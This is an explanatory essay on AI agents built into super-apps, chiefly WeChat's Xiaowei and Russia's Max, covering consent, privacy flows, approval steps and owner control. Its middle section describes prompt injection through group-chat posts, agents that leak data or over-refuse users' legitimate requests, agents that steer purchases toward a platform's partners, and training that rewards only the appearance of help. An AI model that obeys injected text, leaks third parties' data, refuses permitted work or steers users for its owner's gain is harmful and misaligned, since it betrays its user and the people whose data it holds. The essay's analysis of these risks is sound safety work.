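# AI agents inside messaging and payment platforms: oversight, consent and manipulation

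## What changes when one agent can read messages, spend money and contact friends

An AI agent answers questions and also takes actions for a user, such as sending a message or making a purchase. Companies have begun to place agents inside super-apps, which combine messaging, payments and many outside services in one app. The outside services run as mini-programs, so a customer can order food or hail a taxi without leaving the app. Tencent's WeChat, the largest super-app in China, now contains an assistant named Xiaowei, and Meta has its own agent, Muse. *Super-appification* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2024) compared 41 super-apps from around the world and described their common aim as becoming deeply integrated into everyday life and earning revenue from its essential activities.

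The company that runs the app (the platform owner) holds messages, payments and the social graph, which records whom a user knows and how they interact. A messaging app builds this graph automatically from who writes to whom, how often, and in which groups. An agent with access to all this data can save its user much tedious work. It also raises questions about who can check and stop it, what the user and her friends have agreed to, and who can steer the user or the agent.

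### A dinner and an $84 bill

Suppose that Ruth tells her agent to arrange dinner with her friend Daniel this week and to settle the bill, which comes to $84.

The agent has to read Ruth's chats with Daniel, where he has proposed some evenings and mentioned a shellfish allergy. It also has to read her calendar, and her payment records to find the right card and match the bill. Then it has to write to Daniel to agree on an evening, send him a calendar invitation, and send a booking request to the restaurant's mini-program. Finally, it pays the restaurant $84. It may also ask Daniel for his half, $42, though Ruth's instruction doesn't say whether it should.

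Personal data on a real phone overlaps in the same way. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) simulates an iPhone with 26 apps, all belonging to one invented person whose contacts appear in the chat, payment and email apps. One takeaway order leaves traces in the food app, the bank app and the inbox. The best agent tested completed 52% of all tasks, but only 37% of those that spanned several apps. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are dated, but the failures are still instructive. In one run, the agent reached the checkout for a restaurant order, spent its remaining steps on a payment-confirmation switch, and never opened the chat app to post the required update. A similar failure for Ruth would leave her table booking unfinished and her friend uninformed.

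### Twelve flows where there were three

Ruth's agent draws on three data sources (chats, calendar and payment records) and can send information through four channels (chat messages, calendar invitations, booking requests, and payments with their notes). Information from any source can go out through any channel, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 possible flows. The table lists what each flow has to carry for the dinner.

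| Source | Chat message to Daniel | Calendar invitation | Booking request | Payment and its note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | The evening he proposed | The place they chose | His allergy | Nothing |
| Calendar | Ruth's free evenings | The free slot | The time of the table | Nothing |
| Payment records | His share, if they split the bill | Nothing | Nothing | The $84 and the card to charge |

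With three separate apps, only three of these twelve flows run inside an app: chats feed messages, the calendar feeds invitations, and payment records feed payments. Ruth handles the other nine by reading something in one place and typing it in another. She filters as she copies, usually without noticing. For example, she copies "Friday at seven" and leaves out the clinic appointment on the line above. Much of the old protection came from having a person do the copying. A single agent can run all twelve flows without her, and a fourth source, such as her location, would add four more. The count doesn't measure how likely any particular flow is to go wrong, and it treats "a chat message" as one channel although Ruth may have several hundred contacts.

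Eight of the twelve flows carry something needed for the dinner, so blocking them would stop the service from working. The problem is which details they carry. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is kept when the flow of information follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Under this theory, Daniel's allergy can be shared with the restaurant but not in a group chat with his colleagues.

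*PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for privacy checks inside agents, turns the theory into five things to establish about each flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it may be shared. It also classifies common failures, each of which Ruth's clinic appointment can illustrate. The agent might tell Daniel that Ruth can't meet on Thursday because of the clinic, when he only needs to know that she can't meet. It might put the reason in the description of an invitation that other guests can open. Or it might leave out the clinic but write that Ruth is fasting until noon on Thursday and needs a quiet evening afterwards, from which Daniel, who knows her history, infers the appointment. A filter that scans outgoing text for sensitive words will probably miss that last message.

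In January 2026, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), listed risks that include the concentration of personal information in assistants and purposes for processing data that are so broad they cover almost any task.

### Messages under Ruth's name

A message that the agent sends from Ruth's account arrives under her name, in a thread that may go back years, and Daniel will trust it as much as he trusts Ruth. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) leaves open, as a product question, whether the assistant should identify itself or be allowed "minimal forms of impersonation". The law governing human agents has long addressed this issue. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that people who deal with an agent need to know whom it represents so that they can decide whether to do business at all, and that computer science has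 mostly considered only the user and the machine. That leaves out third parties like Daniel, who are not the agent's users but whose data it handles or whom it contacts.

Many of these actions are also hard to take back. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that disclosures cannot always be undone and that transfers of funds may be difficult to reverse. The guide is for companies, but a dinner can also be judged by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before someone else has to make a decision. If nothing interrupts Ruth's agent, it could make a wrong payment and message anyone she knows. If the app asks her before each payment, the agent can still send messages, which may be worse. Daniel can return $42 that he should never have received, but he will still remember being asked for $42 by a friend who had meant to treat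 him.

### Intention and authority

Here, an aligned agent does what its user intends, stays within what the user has authorised, and does not serve the platform owner or an outsider against the user. Other writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. Gabriel and Keeling, in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also count society among the parties and want assistants "loyal but not too loyal". The narrower definition does not protect Daniel, because an agent could serve Ruth faithfully by searching his old messages for hints of what he can afford.

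Ruth's intentions can also differ from what she has authorised, because nobody spells out everything. Under the legal doctrine of implied authority, an agent may do what it reasonably understands the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a human agent has up to $100 to get a document delivered by ten in the morning. The agent could reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post, but an agent who spent $150 would owe the extra $50. By the same reasoning, "settle the bill" covers the $84 and arguably a normal tip. Whether it covers asking Daniel for money depends on things about the friendship that Ruth never wrote down, and the law has no way to fine software that guesses wrong.

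Apps replace this kind of judgement with permissions and approval requests. A permission lets an agent or app read certain data or take certain actions. The user typically grants it once, before anyone knows the details of a particular case. An approval request is a question put to the user before the agent takes a specific action, such as "Pay $84 to this restaurant?" The user can see the payee and the amount before deciding, but each request interrupts her.

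Permission to spend money does not by itself give an agent authority to enter into a contract. OpenAI describes an agent that processes a company's invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the sum within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Ruth's agent could make the same mistake by buying a year's membership in a dining club because members get the Friday tables.

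### Four sources of harm

The first risk is the agent's own error, which requires no ill will from anyone. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace of six apps, with no attacker involved. Each answer had to include some items and leave out others. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the required items but leaked in 98.3% of scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7%.

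These rates do not carry over to daily life, because the researchers searched for scenarios that tripped up other models, and they treat the numbers as a ranking. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a friend, Nora, the remaining items on a to-do list. It sent all twelve, including items about the plumber, the vet and an outside business contact. The scoring counted four of them as leaks, though a user might fairly reply that the agent did what the message asked. A simple change to the instructions still reduced leakage. When three of the models had to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leakage among the tasks they attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and they completed more of the work.

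Outsiders can also deliberately misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data and then follows as an instruction. A stranger might post a message in one of Ruth's group chats telling any agent that reads it to forward her recent payments. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says this weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's post as one sequence and cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a means of sending data out.

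Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three, as one arranging the dinner would, should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid the problem by reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, but the agent arranging the dinner would still have to read the restaurant's booking page, which is untrusted. Messages from friends may not be safe either, since one of Meta's own examples of an attack is a hijacked agent that sends phishing messages to the victim's friends. The remaining safeguard is human approval, but Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm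 a warning blindly.

An outsider can also get private information from an agent just by asking for it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that talk to one person on behalf of another. They illustrate the danger with a car seller's agent that reveals the seller's secret minimum of $12,000 as soon as the buyer asks. Of the 13 models they tested, nine failed the person they represented in under 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's legitimate requests. The prompts and training methods they tried reduced either improper disclosures or improper refusals but increased the other. Li has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone.

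The platform owner's commercial interests can lead an agent to act against its user even if nobody has hacked it. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Ruth's $84 dinner could happen the same way if only one of two restaurants pays the platform owner a commission. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies with this much control over an assistant owe its users a duty of loyalty, which they can breach even when no user is harmed. Lange thinks users cannot protect themselves because they cannot see the training data or the tests, and so cannot verify whose interests the system serves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also favours this proposed duty, but notes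 that fiduciary law does not currently cover conversational AI.

The owner also designs the screens. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make. An example would be an approval request with a large "Book and pay" button and a faint grey link to other restaurants. Ruth's tap on that button would be weak evidence of what she wanted.

An agent can persuade its user in ways that serve the owner's interest, but it can also do so without anyone having planned it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, explains that developers want a helpful model and reward the answers that people like. When those answers aren't the helpful ones, training favours a model that leaves people believing they have received help. An agent with Ruth's chats and spending history could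 tell her that Daniel has sounded low lately and would love the more expensive place, which might be true. None of the controls described so far would catch this, because the agent has permission, the approval request shows the correct $84, and Ruth says yes. Detecting the effect would require comparing her choices with what she, or many users like her, choose without the agent's advice.

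## WeChat's Xiaowei: an assistant built into a super-app

If Ruth and Daniel used WeChat, Tencent would already hold their chats, Ruth's payment records and the restaurant's mini-program. Xiaowei can work with all of these. So far, Tencent has left the final confirmation of a payment to the user. That would protect Ruth's money fairly well, but it would do much less to protect her data or her choice of restaurant.

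### From a small test to 30 million daily users

On 8 June 2026, Tencent invited the companies behind WeChat's mini-programs to connect their services to the app's AI. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) lists Meituan, Trip.com, Tongcheng and Didi among the first to join. *AI助手小微偷看用户隐私？* (2026), a report by the news site Jiemian (界面新闻), dates the first small user test to 20 June. Testers saw two green dots, like a pair of eyes, in the corner of WeChat's main screen. They could ask Xiaowei by voice or text to order a coffee, call a taxi or change a setting.

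Tencent was then aiming for a full public launch in the third quarter, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (虎嗅网, 2026), an overview on the business site Huxiu, reports that by mid-August users could call up Xiaowei from 16 places in the app. The test reached the desktop version in September.

Tencent had not fully launched Xiaowei by the end of the third quarter. On 18 November it released the assistant's first user figure, 30 million people a day. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) also gives WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts, so Xiaowei reaches roughly 2% of them, though daily and monthly counts aren't exactly comparable. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the same day that the company was still widening the pool of test users, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯刘炽平：微信“小微”日活达3000万* (2026).

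Lau also said that Xiaowei runs on a small model to keep each request cheap, because Tencent wants it to serve every WeChat user, whereas many agents serve only paying customers. 钛媒体's *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”* reports that Lau expects Xiaowei to become as powerful as Meta's Muse at some point. For now it is weaker, and small models tend to make more mistakes on long tasks, which is another reason to keep a person involved.

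### How a request becomes an order

WeChat's guide for developers traces an order for a latte with less sugar. The page, 微信's *运行机制* (微信 is WeChat's Chinese name, and the title means "operating mechanism"), divides the work between the user's phone, Tencent's servers, where the language model runs, and the café's own servers. The café's developers have prepared a package that Tencent calls a skill. It contains a description of the service, the functions that the model may call, and the cards that show results to the user. The order then runs as follows:

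1. The user says or types the order. The phone sends it to Tencent's servers, which load the café's skill.
2. The model decides to call the café's function for confirming an order and sends that instruction to the phone.
3. The phone downloads the café's code, runs it in an environment separate from the ordinary mini-program, and identifies the user through her WeChat login.
4. The café's servers create an order and return the details.
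5. The model tells the phone to show the order on a card, with a button for confirming payment.
6. The user taps the button. The phone reports the tap to the model, which calls the café's payment function.
7. The café's code fetches the payment details and opens WeChat Pay's checkout. Afterwards it checks whether the payment went through, and a new card shows the result.

This was the design in June 2026, and Tencent changed the last two steps in July.

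The model picks a function and fills in its inputs, but only the café's code operates the café's systems, so nobody can get a skill that only sells drinks to book a flight. The model also has to pick the right skill. The user in this example named the café, but in a walk-through by Tencent Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, the user only asks for a to-do note about buying milk, and the AI selects a skill by itself. Someone who asks for a latte without naming a café leaves the choice of café open in the same way.

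### Two ways to connect a service

A café that writes a skill is using what Tencent calls developer mode. Automatic mode needs no extra programming. In this mode, WeChat reads the mini-program's source code when reviewing it to work out what the service can do, according to Crossing the River's *4 Million Mini-Programs, One AI Agent*, a translated summary of a Chinese newspaper report. A developer can switch on both modes at once. Tencent needs the developer's authorisation before it connects a service, according to Cheng (2026), in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*.

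Automatic mode takes no work from the developer but gives up control over how the AI understands and presents the service. Developer mode takes more work, and each skill has to pass an evaluation. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天* gives the pass marks as 80 for service delivery, interaction and performance, and 60 for the range of situations covered. The publisher labels this October article as AI-generated, so its details need some caution. The article also reports that Tencent has not published the rules for ranking the services that pass. It quotes a warning in Tencent's guide that WeChat's AI will not recommend or call a mini-program that hasn't connected, which would leave a small restaurant little choice but to connect.

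In June, the blogger 卫夕指北 tried Xiaowei for a day and found that it still often read and operated a mini-program's pages instead of showing cards from a skill (*微信6年来最大改版*). To finish buying a cinema ticket, the user had to go into the mini-program. The difference matters for oversight because Tencent can limit what a skill does by shortening its list of functions. An agent that operates pages can in principle press any button on them, so another safeguard has to keep it from pressing "pay".

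### The last tap

In the trials that reporters published, Xiaowei stopped before payment. Zheng (2026), in *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout*, describes an order for milk tea. Xiaowei took about a minute to produce a link to the right drink, leaving only the payment to confirm. 虎嗅网 retells a similar test, in which a reporter asked for an iced drink without sugar and picked one of several suggestions. A Meituan page then opened at the payment step, with the shop, temperature and sugar level filled in. Xiaowei also drafts posts for Moments, WeChat's feed of friends' updates, but the user must press the button to publish them, even if she has told Xiaowei to publish directly.

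Tencent has since added a restriction to developer mode. 微信's *更新日志* (2026), the developer changelog, lists 20 functions that a skill's code could no longer use from 3 July when the agent calls that code. They include making payments, checking the payment password, sharing, making phone calls, and choosing an address or file. Developers can still use these functions on a card, or on a mini-program page that Xiaowei hands over to the user.

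For the latte, this means the model no longer acts between the user's tap and the checkout. In the June design it did, and it could have called the payment function too early, although WeChat Pay's checkout would still have appeared. The October article in 钛媒体 suggests that such mistakes were a real concern. Developers had to phrase their code's replies to the model carefully, for example by saying that the order had been found and that the model should wait for the user to confirm, because a bare instruction to show the card might lead the model to skip the confirmation.

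On the same day in July, WeChat began letting developers use one function's reply to specify which function runs next. A merchant's code can therefore lead the agent through several steps, but no longer all the way to a payment.

Tencent could loosen the setting that makes Xiaowei stop at the merchant's payment page. Lau said in August that the prototype could technically run complex sequences, but that Tencent had deliberately made it ask the user to confirm each step. 虎嗅网 also sees a commercial motive, since stopping there leaves the order and the customer relationship with the merchant. WeChat Pay already has a card designed for payments by agents.

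### What happens before the payment page

If Xiaowei filled in $840 instead of $84, this design would give Ruth a chance to notice the error before any money left her account.

It is less clear whether users must confirm a message before Xiaowei sends it. Zheng wrote in June that Xiaowei could not yet send messages. 界面新闻, which also tested it early, lists a birthday message to one's mother and a money transfer among the commands users can give, but describes manual confirmation only for orders through mini-programs. By October, 虎嗅网 described Xiaowei as sending messages on instruction. If it does so without a final tap from the user, the stop at the payment page would not prevent the mistaken request to Daniel for $42.

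Information also reaches the business before the user is asked to approve anything. In the latte example, the café's servers have the user's identity and an open order by step 4, but she doesn't tap anything until step 6. A restaurant connected in the same way could have Daniel's allergy in its booking system before Ruth saw anything to approve.

The July change did not remove every sensitive function. 微信's *API 支持列表*, the June table of what a skill's code can use, includes the user's location, phone number, step count and face verification, and none of these is among the 20 removals. Some of them may show their own permission prompt before a merchant gets the data.

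Xiaowei settles on a restaurant, or at least a shortlist, even earlier, before Ruth approves the $84. In the tests, users ordering a cup of tea from the chain Heytea could choose between the chain's own mini-program and Meituan's, but they could not see why those two came up. 信報's *微信小微日活躍用戶數達3000萬* (2026) reports that WeChat has promised Xiaowei will create no conflict of interest with the companies that provide services. That promise is made to sellers and does not protect customers from being steered toward companies that pay.

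### The privacy dispute of September 2026

On 15 September a blogger claimed that Xiaowei could read deleted chats and that users couldn't turn it off. "WeChat AI privacy" soon trended on the microblogging site Weibo, 红星新闻 reported in *“微信AI隐私”冲上热搜，微信员工回应：不会偷看聊天记录* (2026).

A WeChat employee who posts as 客村小蒋 replied the same day. The employee wrote that Xiaowei can access only what the user can see, which excludes deleted Moments posts, and that it suggests questions based on the accounts she follows and the content she has browsed. The employee denied that Xiaowei "directly reads chat records", saying it reads a chat only when the user taps "Ask Xiaowei" there. According to the employee, the app then reads messages stored on the phone and does not keep the originals after analysing them. Tencent's customer service told 界面新闻 that Xiaowei uses the messages only for that answer, and that Tencent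 does not save them or train on them.

WeChat admits that Xiaowei can read private chats but denies that it does so unasked. This fits what 卫夕指北 saw in June, when Xiaowei drafted replies from the context of a chat, and the reports that it reads chats locally. But the assurance is narrower than "we don't read your chats", and it leaves some practical matters unsettled.

Accounts differ on how much Xiaowei reads. 界面新闻 quotes the employee's post as saying that it reads the chat records "you specify". *微信回应“AI助手小微隐私质疑”* (范, 2026), published some hours earlier, quotes the same post as referring to "the most recent chat information". Perhaps the employee edited the post. Customer service referred to recent information in the current window. If Ruth specifies the messages, she decides which of Daniel's words go into the analysis. If the app takes the most recent ones, she may include something he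 wrote in confidence an hour ago.

The employee's answer on deletion also didn't fully address the blogger's worry about deleted chats, because the example was about deleted Moments posts. If WeChat applies the general rule as described, it would cover both, since the user can't see either.

Even if Xiaowei reads chats on the user's phone, it may analyse them elsewhere. WeChat announced in November that it expects some of Xiaowei's reasoning to run on users' devices in the future, according to 信報, so at least part of it must have run elsewhere in September. The text of a chat probably left the phone for Xiaowei to summarise it, even if Tencent discarded it immediately afterwards. The employee's promise also covers only the original messages. Xiaowei has a memory, which users can switch off in its settings, and a summary such as "Daniel can't eat shellfish" might stay there after the messages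 are gone.

The blogger had a point about the off switch. 虎嗅网 reports that when the test began, customer service confirmed that Xiaowei was built in and that users could not turn it off for the time being. The memory switch limits what Xiaowei retains but does not turn the assistant off.

All of these assurances come from Tencent. They may well be accurate, but Ruth cannot check them from her screen, and Daniel would not learn that she had tapped the button.

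### Agents from outside WeChat

Tencent has been much stricter with agents that it doesn't control. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant read the screen and tapped through apps as a person would. Users soon reported that WeChat logged them out when the assistant operated it, and ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function within days. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that existing security checks might have caused the logouts.

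There is a decent security argument for such a block. A phone assistant of this kind sees every message on the screen, including those from people who never chose to use it, and WeChat may be unable to distinguish the owner's taps from those of a hijacked agent. But ByteDance is a competitor, so Tencent would have had reason to keep its agent out even if it had been safe. Tencent's own practice complicates the argument, because Xiaowei's automatic mode operates other companies' mini-programs much as Doubao operated WeChat. Those companies have agreed to this, whereas only the phone's owner had agreed to Doubao's use of WeChat, which Tencent did not accept as enough.

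In June 2026 Tencent began allowing a narrower form of access to WeChat. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that WeChat had been working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let a phone's built-in assistant send messages and start voice or video calls. Honor had already released the function on some phones. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, but Tencent had blocked outside assistants from further access to the app. Under the new arrangement, as Crossing the River describes it, the user speaks to the phone's assistant and WeChat carries out the instruction. WeChat can then check or refuse a specific request, such as a message to a named contact, and the phone's assistant does not need to read the rest of the screen.

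Since March, users have been able to connect OpenClaw, an agent they install themselves, to one-to-one WeChat chats through a plugin named ClawBot. According to 虎嗅网, the plugin gives no access to group chats or mini-programs. Even Yuanbao, Tencent's separate chatbot, works only with what users send it and cannot operate WeChat Pay or most mini-programs. Users who distrust Xiaowei therefore can't simply give the same job to a competitor.

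### Chinese rules that apply to the agent

General data law already covers part of this. China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law requires a legal basis for handling personal data, often consent, and limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose. People can withdraw consent where a company relies on it. Handling sensitive data, including health, financial accounts and a person's movements, requires separate consent. Automated decisions must be transparent and not produce unreasonable differences in price, which could matter if an agent showed Ruth a more expensive table than someone else. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services also forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal data or unlawfully retain inputs that could identify a user. Tencent's promise to use chat messages and then discard them is consistent with those measures.

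These rules are hard to apply to the dinner, because Ruth can tap "Ask Xiaowei" but the allergy is Daniel's health data. The 2021 law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or household affairs. That exemption would probably cover Ruth, but it is hard to see how it would cover Tencent.

Lawmakers wrote both texts before agents could shop or send messages for millions of people. A mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications was in preparation in October 2026, according to the AI-generated article in 钛媒体, which cites trade press. The article predicts that the standard will require clear authorisation and an audit trail, a record of what the agent did that people can review.

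WeChat already offers developers something like this. According to the 微信 changelog, since 24 June they have been able to follow and replay the conversations that they and their testers have with the AI. The changelog lists no equivalent for ordinary users. If the restaurant turned out to know about Ruth's clinic appointment, she would need such a record to find out whether Xiaowei had passed it on.

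## Russia's Max: what the owner of a super-app can see and change

If Tencent gave Ruth a record of what Xiaowei had done, Tencent would also have written it, so how far she could rely on it depends on what a super-app's owner can do inside its own app. In 2026, two groups of researchers examined this for Max, Russia's state-backed super-app. The social-media company VK launched Max in March 2025 and modelled it on WeChat, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026).

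*The Max Messenger* (2026), a report by the digital-security lab InterSecLab, describes how the state promoted the app. Since September 2025, every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia has had to come with Max. The authorities blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and began mass blocking of Telegram in March. Late that month, daily installs of Max from Google Play peaked near 2.9 million. Russians increasingly need the app for government services, including enrolling a child in school, so many who distrust it can't simply delete it.

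### Why Android treats a super-app as one app

*Don't Trust the Super-App* (Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a super-app. The host app is the program the user installs. The mini-programs are made of web pages, which the host displays in a WebView, Android's browser component for apps. A web page can't reach the phone's camera or contacts by itself, so the host provides a bridge, a set of functions the page can call. To get Ruth's phone number, the restaurant's mini-program calls one of these functions, and the host prompts Ruth and passes back an answer.

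Android keeps apps apart by giving each one its own identity, private storage and permissions, so an ordinary app on Ruth's phone can't read her WeChat contacts. According to *Understanding Privacy Over-collection in WeChat Sub-app Ecosystem* (2023), a mini-program from the same developer may be able to read them from inside WeChat. Android gives mini-programs no separate identity or storage, and treats those from Ruth's bank, clinic and restaurant as part of WeChat.

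This also changes who can refuse a permission. When an ordinary app requests Ruth's location, either she or Android can deny the request, and Android enforces the denial. In a super-app, she gives the host access to her location, and the host then controls which mini-programs receive it.

### How the researchers tested Max

Most earlier security researchers trusted the host and looked for malicious mini-programs. Priyanka and colleagues instead assumed that the mini-programs are honest and that the host abuses its position, either by choice or because a government forces it to.

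The researchers ran Max on OnePlus phones unlocked for full control and used a tool that records and alters what a running app does. The Russian version would not log in from abroad, so they sent its traffic through a collaborator's connection in Russia, set up so that Max's check for a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) found nothing. Max publishes no catalogue of mini-programs, so they searched by hand and tried 90, including ones from clinics, banks, shops and government offices. They recorded the calls across the bridge and read Max's own messages to its servers before encryption.

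### Five capabilities

From within Max, the researchers called a standard Android function that copies the pixels in an app's window. It captured the mini-program's screen in 31 of 35 attempts, including a login form that someone was still filling in. This needed no special permission and triggered no alert. The test captured Max's own window and did not show that Max could capture other apps, so The News International's *Russia’s Max app has powerful ‘backdoor’ to spy on users, researchers find* (2026) was too broad in reporting that Max can "secretly screenshot users' devices".

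**Reading and writing stored data.** Whatever a mini-program saves on the phone goes into Max's private storage. All the mini-programs tested also used Max's bridge to save data, although they could have saved it directly. One bank's mini-program passed its notification token through the bridge in readable form. Max offers a "secure" option that encrypts data on the phone, but Max receives the data before encrypting it. The researchers saw a login key for the government's school portal pass through Max this way.

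**Altering running code.** A mini-program can call only three functions in Max, but Max can run any code inside the mini-program's page. Max already injects code for ordinary purposes, such as measuring page load times and adding a file-sharing function that WebView lacks. Injected code has the same powers as the page's own code, so an owner could use it to change the $84 on the restaurant's page or hide a cheaper table. The restaurant's code would have no built-in way to detect the change.

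**Watching and changing network traffic.** Android notifies Max of each request a mini-program makes and lets Max block the request or substitute another response, even though the requests don't run through Max's networking code. The researchers could read trip details from these notices, including the dates, the number of travellers, the flight and the name of a hotel. The notices don't contain everything a user submits, but injected code could read the rest from the page.

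**Controlling logins.** When Ruth opens a mini-program, the host tells it who she is. The host also shows her any consent request and reports her answer. When the researchers refused to share a phone number, Max correctly passed on the refusal, but the mini-program had no way to check. The researchers conclude that Max could impersonate a user to any service it hosts. They did not carry out such an impersonation, so this is the least directly tested of the five. A bank that demands its own password would be harder to fool, at least until the customer has logged in.

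Priyanka and colleagues saw no malicious use of these capabilities, and no sign that Max itself captures mini-programs' screens. They argue that the capabilities result from the architecture, since none required a security flaw. This argument is convincing for screens, storage and code, because Android gives every app these powers over its own WebViews. It is weaker for logins, which depend on how each service identifies its customers. The study covered only one super-app, on Android.

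### What WeChat already collects

There is evidence that WeChat's owner routinely uses the access that running the app gives it. For *What WeChat Knows*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 104 popular mini-programs by hand. They typed marker text into profiles and search boxes and opened particular pages. Then they decrypted what the app sent to WeChat's own servers and looked for the markers and the pages they had visited.

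| What the researchers did | Mini-programs that allowed it | Share that sent it to WeChat | Share among health mini-programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated a profile | 51 | 84.3% | 68.4% of 19 |
| Searched | 85 | 72.9% | 76.7% of 30 |
| Browsed specific pages | 96 | 76.0% | 89.7% of 39 |

When the researchers looked at a pair of shoes, WeChat received the product's name, size and price, and the search that led to it. When they opened a doctor's page in Baidu Health, WeChat received the doctor's name, department and hospital, even though Baidu, not Tencent, runs that service. Neither users nor developers could opt out, though developers could reduce the tracking by keeping revealing details out of their page addresses.

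These figures are probably a minimum, because the researchers counted only data they could read. They used accounts with North American phone numbers, could not test payments, and studied versions of WeChat no newer than April 2024. Tencent may have changed its practice since. In its privacy policy for mainland Chinese accounts, the company disclosed that it logs mini-program use but did not mention an analytics programme.

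WeChat's messaging looked better in Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023), which found that it generally sent only the data it needed to work, again for accounts from outside mainland China.

If Ruth booked the dinner by hand, Tencent could well learn which restaurants she had looked at. An agent that has read her chats also has the reason for the booking and her guest's name.

### An agent run by the same owner

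Neither study of Max tested an agent with access to a user's chats and money. VK runs a chatbot in Max that helps advertisers, according to CNews' *«VK Реклама» запустила ассистент рекламодателя в «Макс»* (2026). Alice AI, an assistant from the Russian technology company Yandex, was among the 90 mini-programs that Priyanka and colleagues tried. As a mini-program, Alice has access that depends on what the bridge provides, while an agent built by VK could have the same access as the host.

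WeChat has also reserved some access for insiders. *SoK* (2023), a survey of super-app security, describes an undocumented function that searches a user's friend list and was meant only for Tencent's own mini-programs.

If Ruth switches off the agent's access to her chats, the switch works only if the owner's software enforces it. Android can block an ordinary app from using the microphone, but it can't block the agent from reading chats that are already inside the owner's app, and often on its servers. Approval requests have the same weakness, because one company writes the question, records her tap and tells the restaurant that she agreed. WeChat's Xiaowei stops before payment because Tencent built it to stop there. If Ruth's bank asked her to confirm the $84 in its own app, outside WeChat, she would have a check that Tencent did not control.

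An approval request also comes too late to keep a draft from the owner. Antipov (2026) reported in *MAX притворился Telegram и начал читать ссылки ещё до отправки* on 5 December 2026 that a researcher had found VK's systems opening links, under the label "TelegramBot", before the user sent the message. There may be an innocent explanation, since messaging apps often fetch a page to prepare a preview, but the "send" button would still control only what reaches Daniel.

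### Why outsiders can't audit the owner

InterSecLab spent nine weeks reading Max's traffic from inside the app. Its most important finding was that VK can change what Max does for a single account, from its own servers, without an update or any visible sign. The settings include whether Max transcribes voice messages, whether it looks for a VPN, and which outside services may receive the user's identity. Two people using the same version on the same day may therefore have quite different apps, so the lab concludes that "no single analysis can describe Max in full".

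The app also shuts down when it detects analysis tools. InterSecLab still established that Max lacks end-to-end encryption, which would make messages readable only to the people in a conversation. VK can therefore read every message. Max's "secret chats" only delete messages on a timer, according to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils individual* (2026). Telegram uses the same name for chats that are end-to-end encrypted, so a user who has switched from Telegram could easily assume that Max's are too.

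An agent would be even harder to audit, because its model and many of its rules run on the owner's servers. Researchers could mention a made-up allergy in a test account's chats and check whether it appeared in a restaurant's booking. This would catch some leaks to outsiders, but not the owner's internal use of the information. Finding no leaks would also apply only to the accounts tested. Test accounts are difficult to get, too, and WeChat froze one that Wang and colleagues used, citing suspicious activity.

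A regulator with access to the servers could learn much more. In Russia, though, users may also need protection from the state.

### Is a capability a harm?

Neither study found VK abusing Max against anyone, and having the power to do so is not evidence that it has. Google and Apple also have extensive control over the phones that run their software, and most people accept this. Max has rejected earlier allegations and says it uses the data to maintain the quality of its service, according to TechRadar's *Russia's state-backed MAX app may know if you are using a VPN*.

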